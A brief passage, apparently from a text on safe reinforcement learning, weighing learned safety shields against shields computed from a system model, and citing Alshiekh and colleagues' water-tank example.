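A learned shield therefore seems reasonable for robots that can bump into each other without much harm, but not as the only protection against an accident that must never happen. Where such an accident is possible, writing a model first, even a rough one, is worth considerable effort. Alshiekh and colleagues needed only a few facts about flow rates and valve timing to compute a shield for their water tank.
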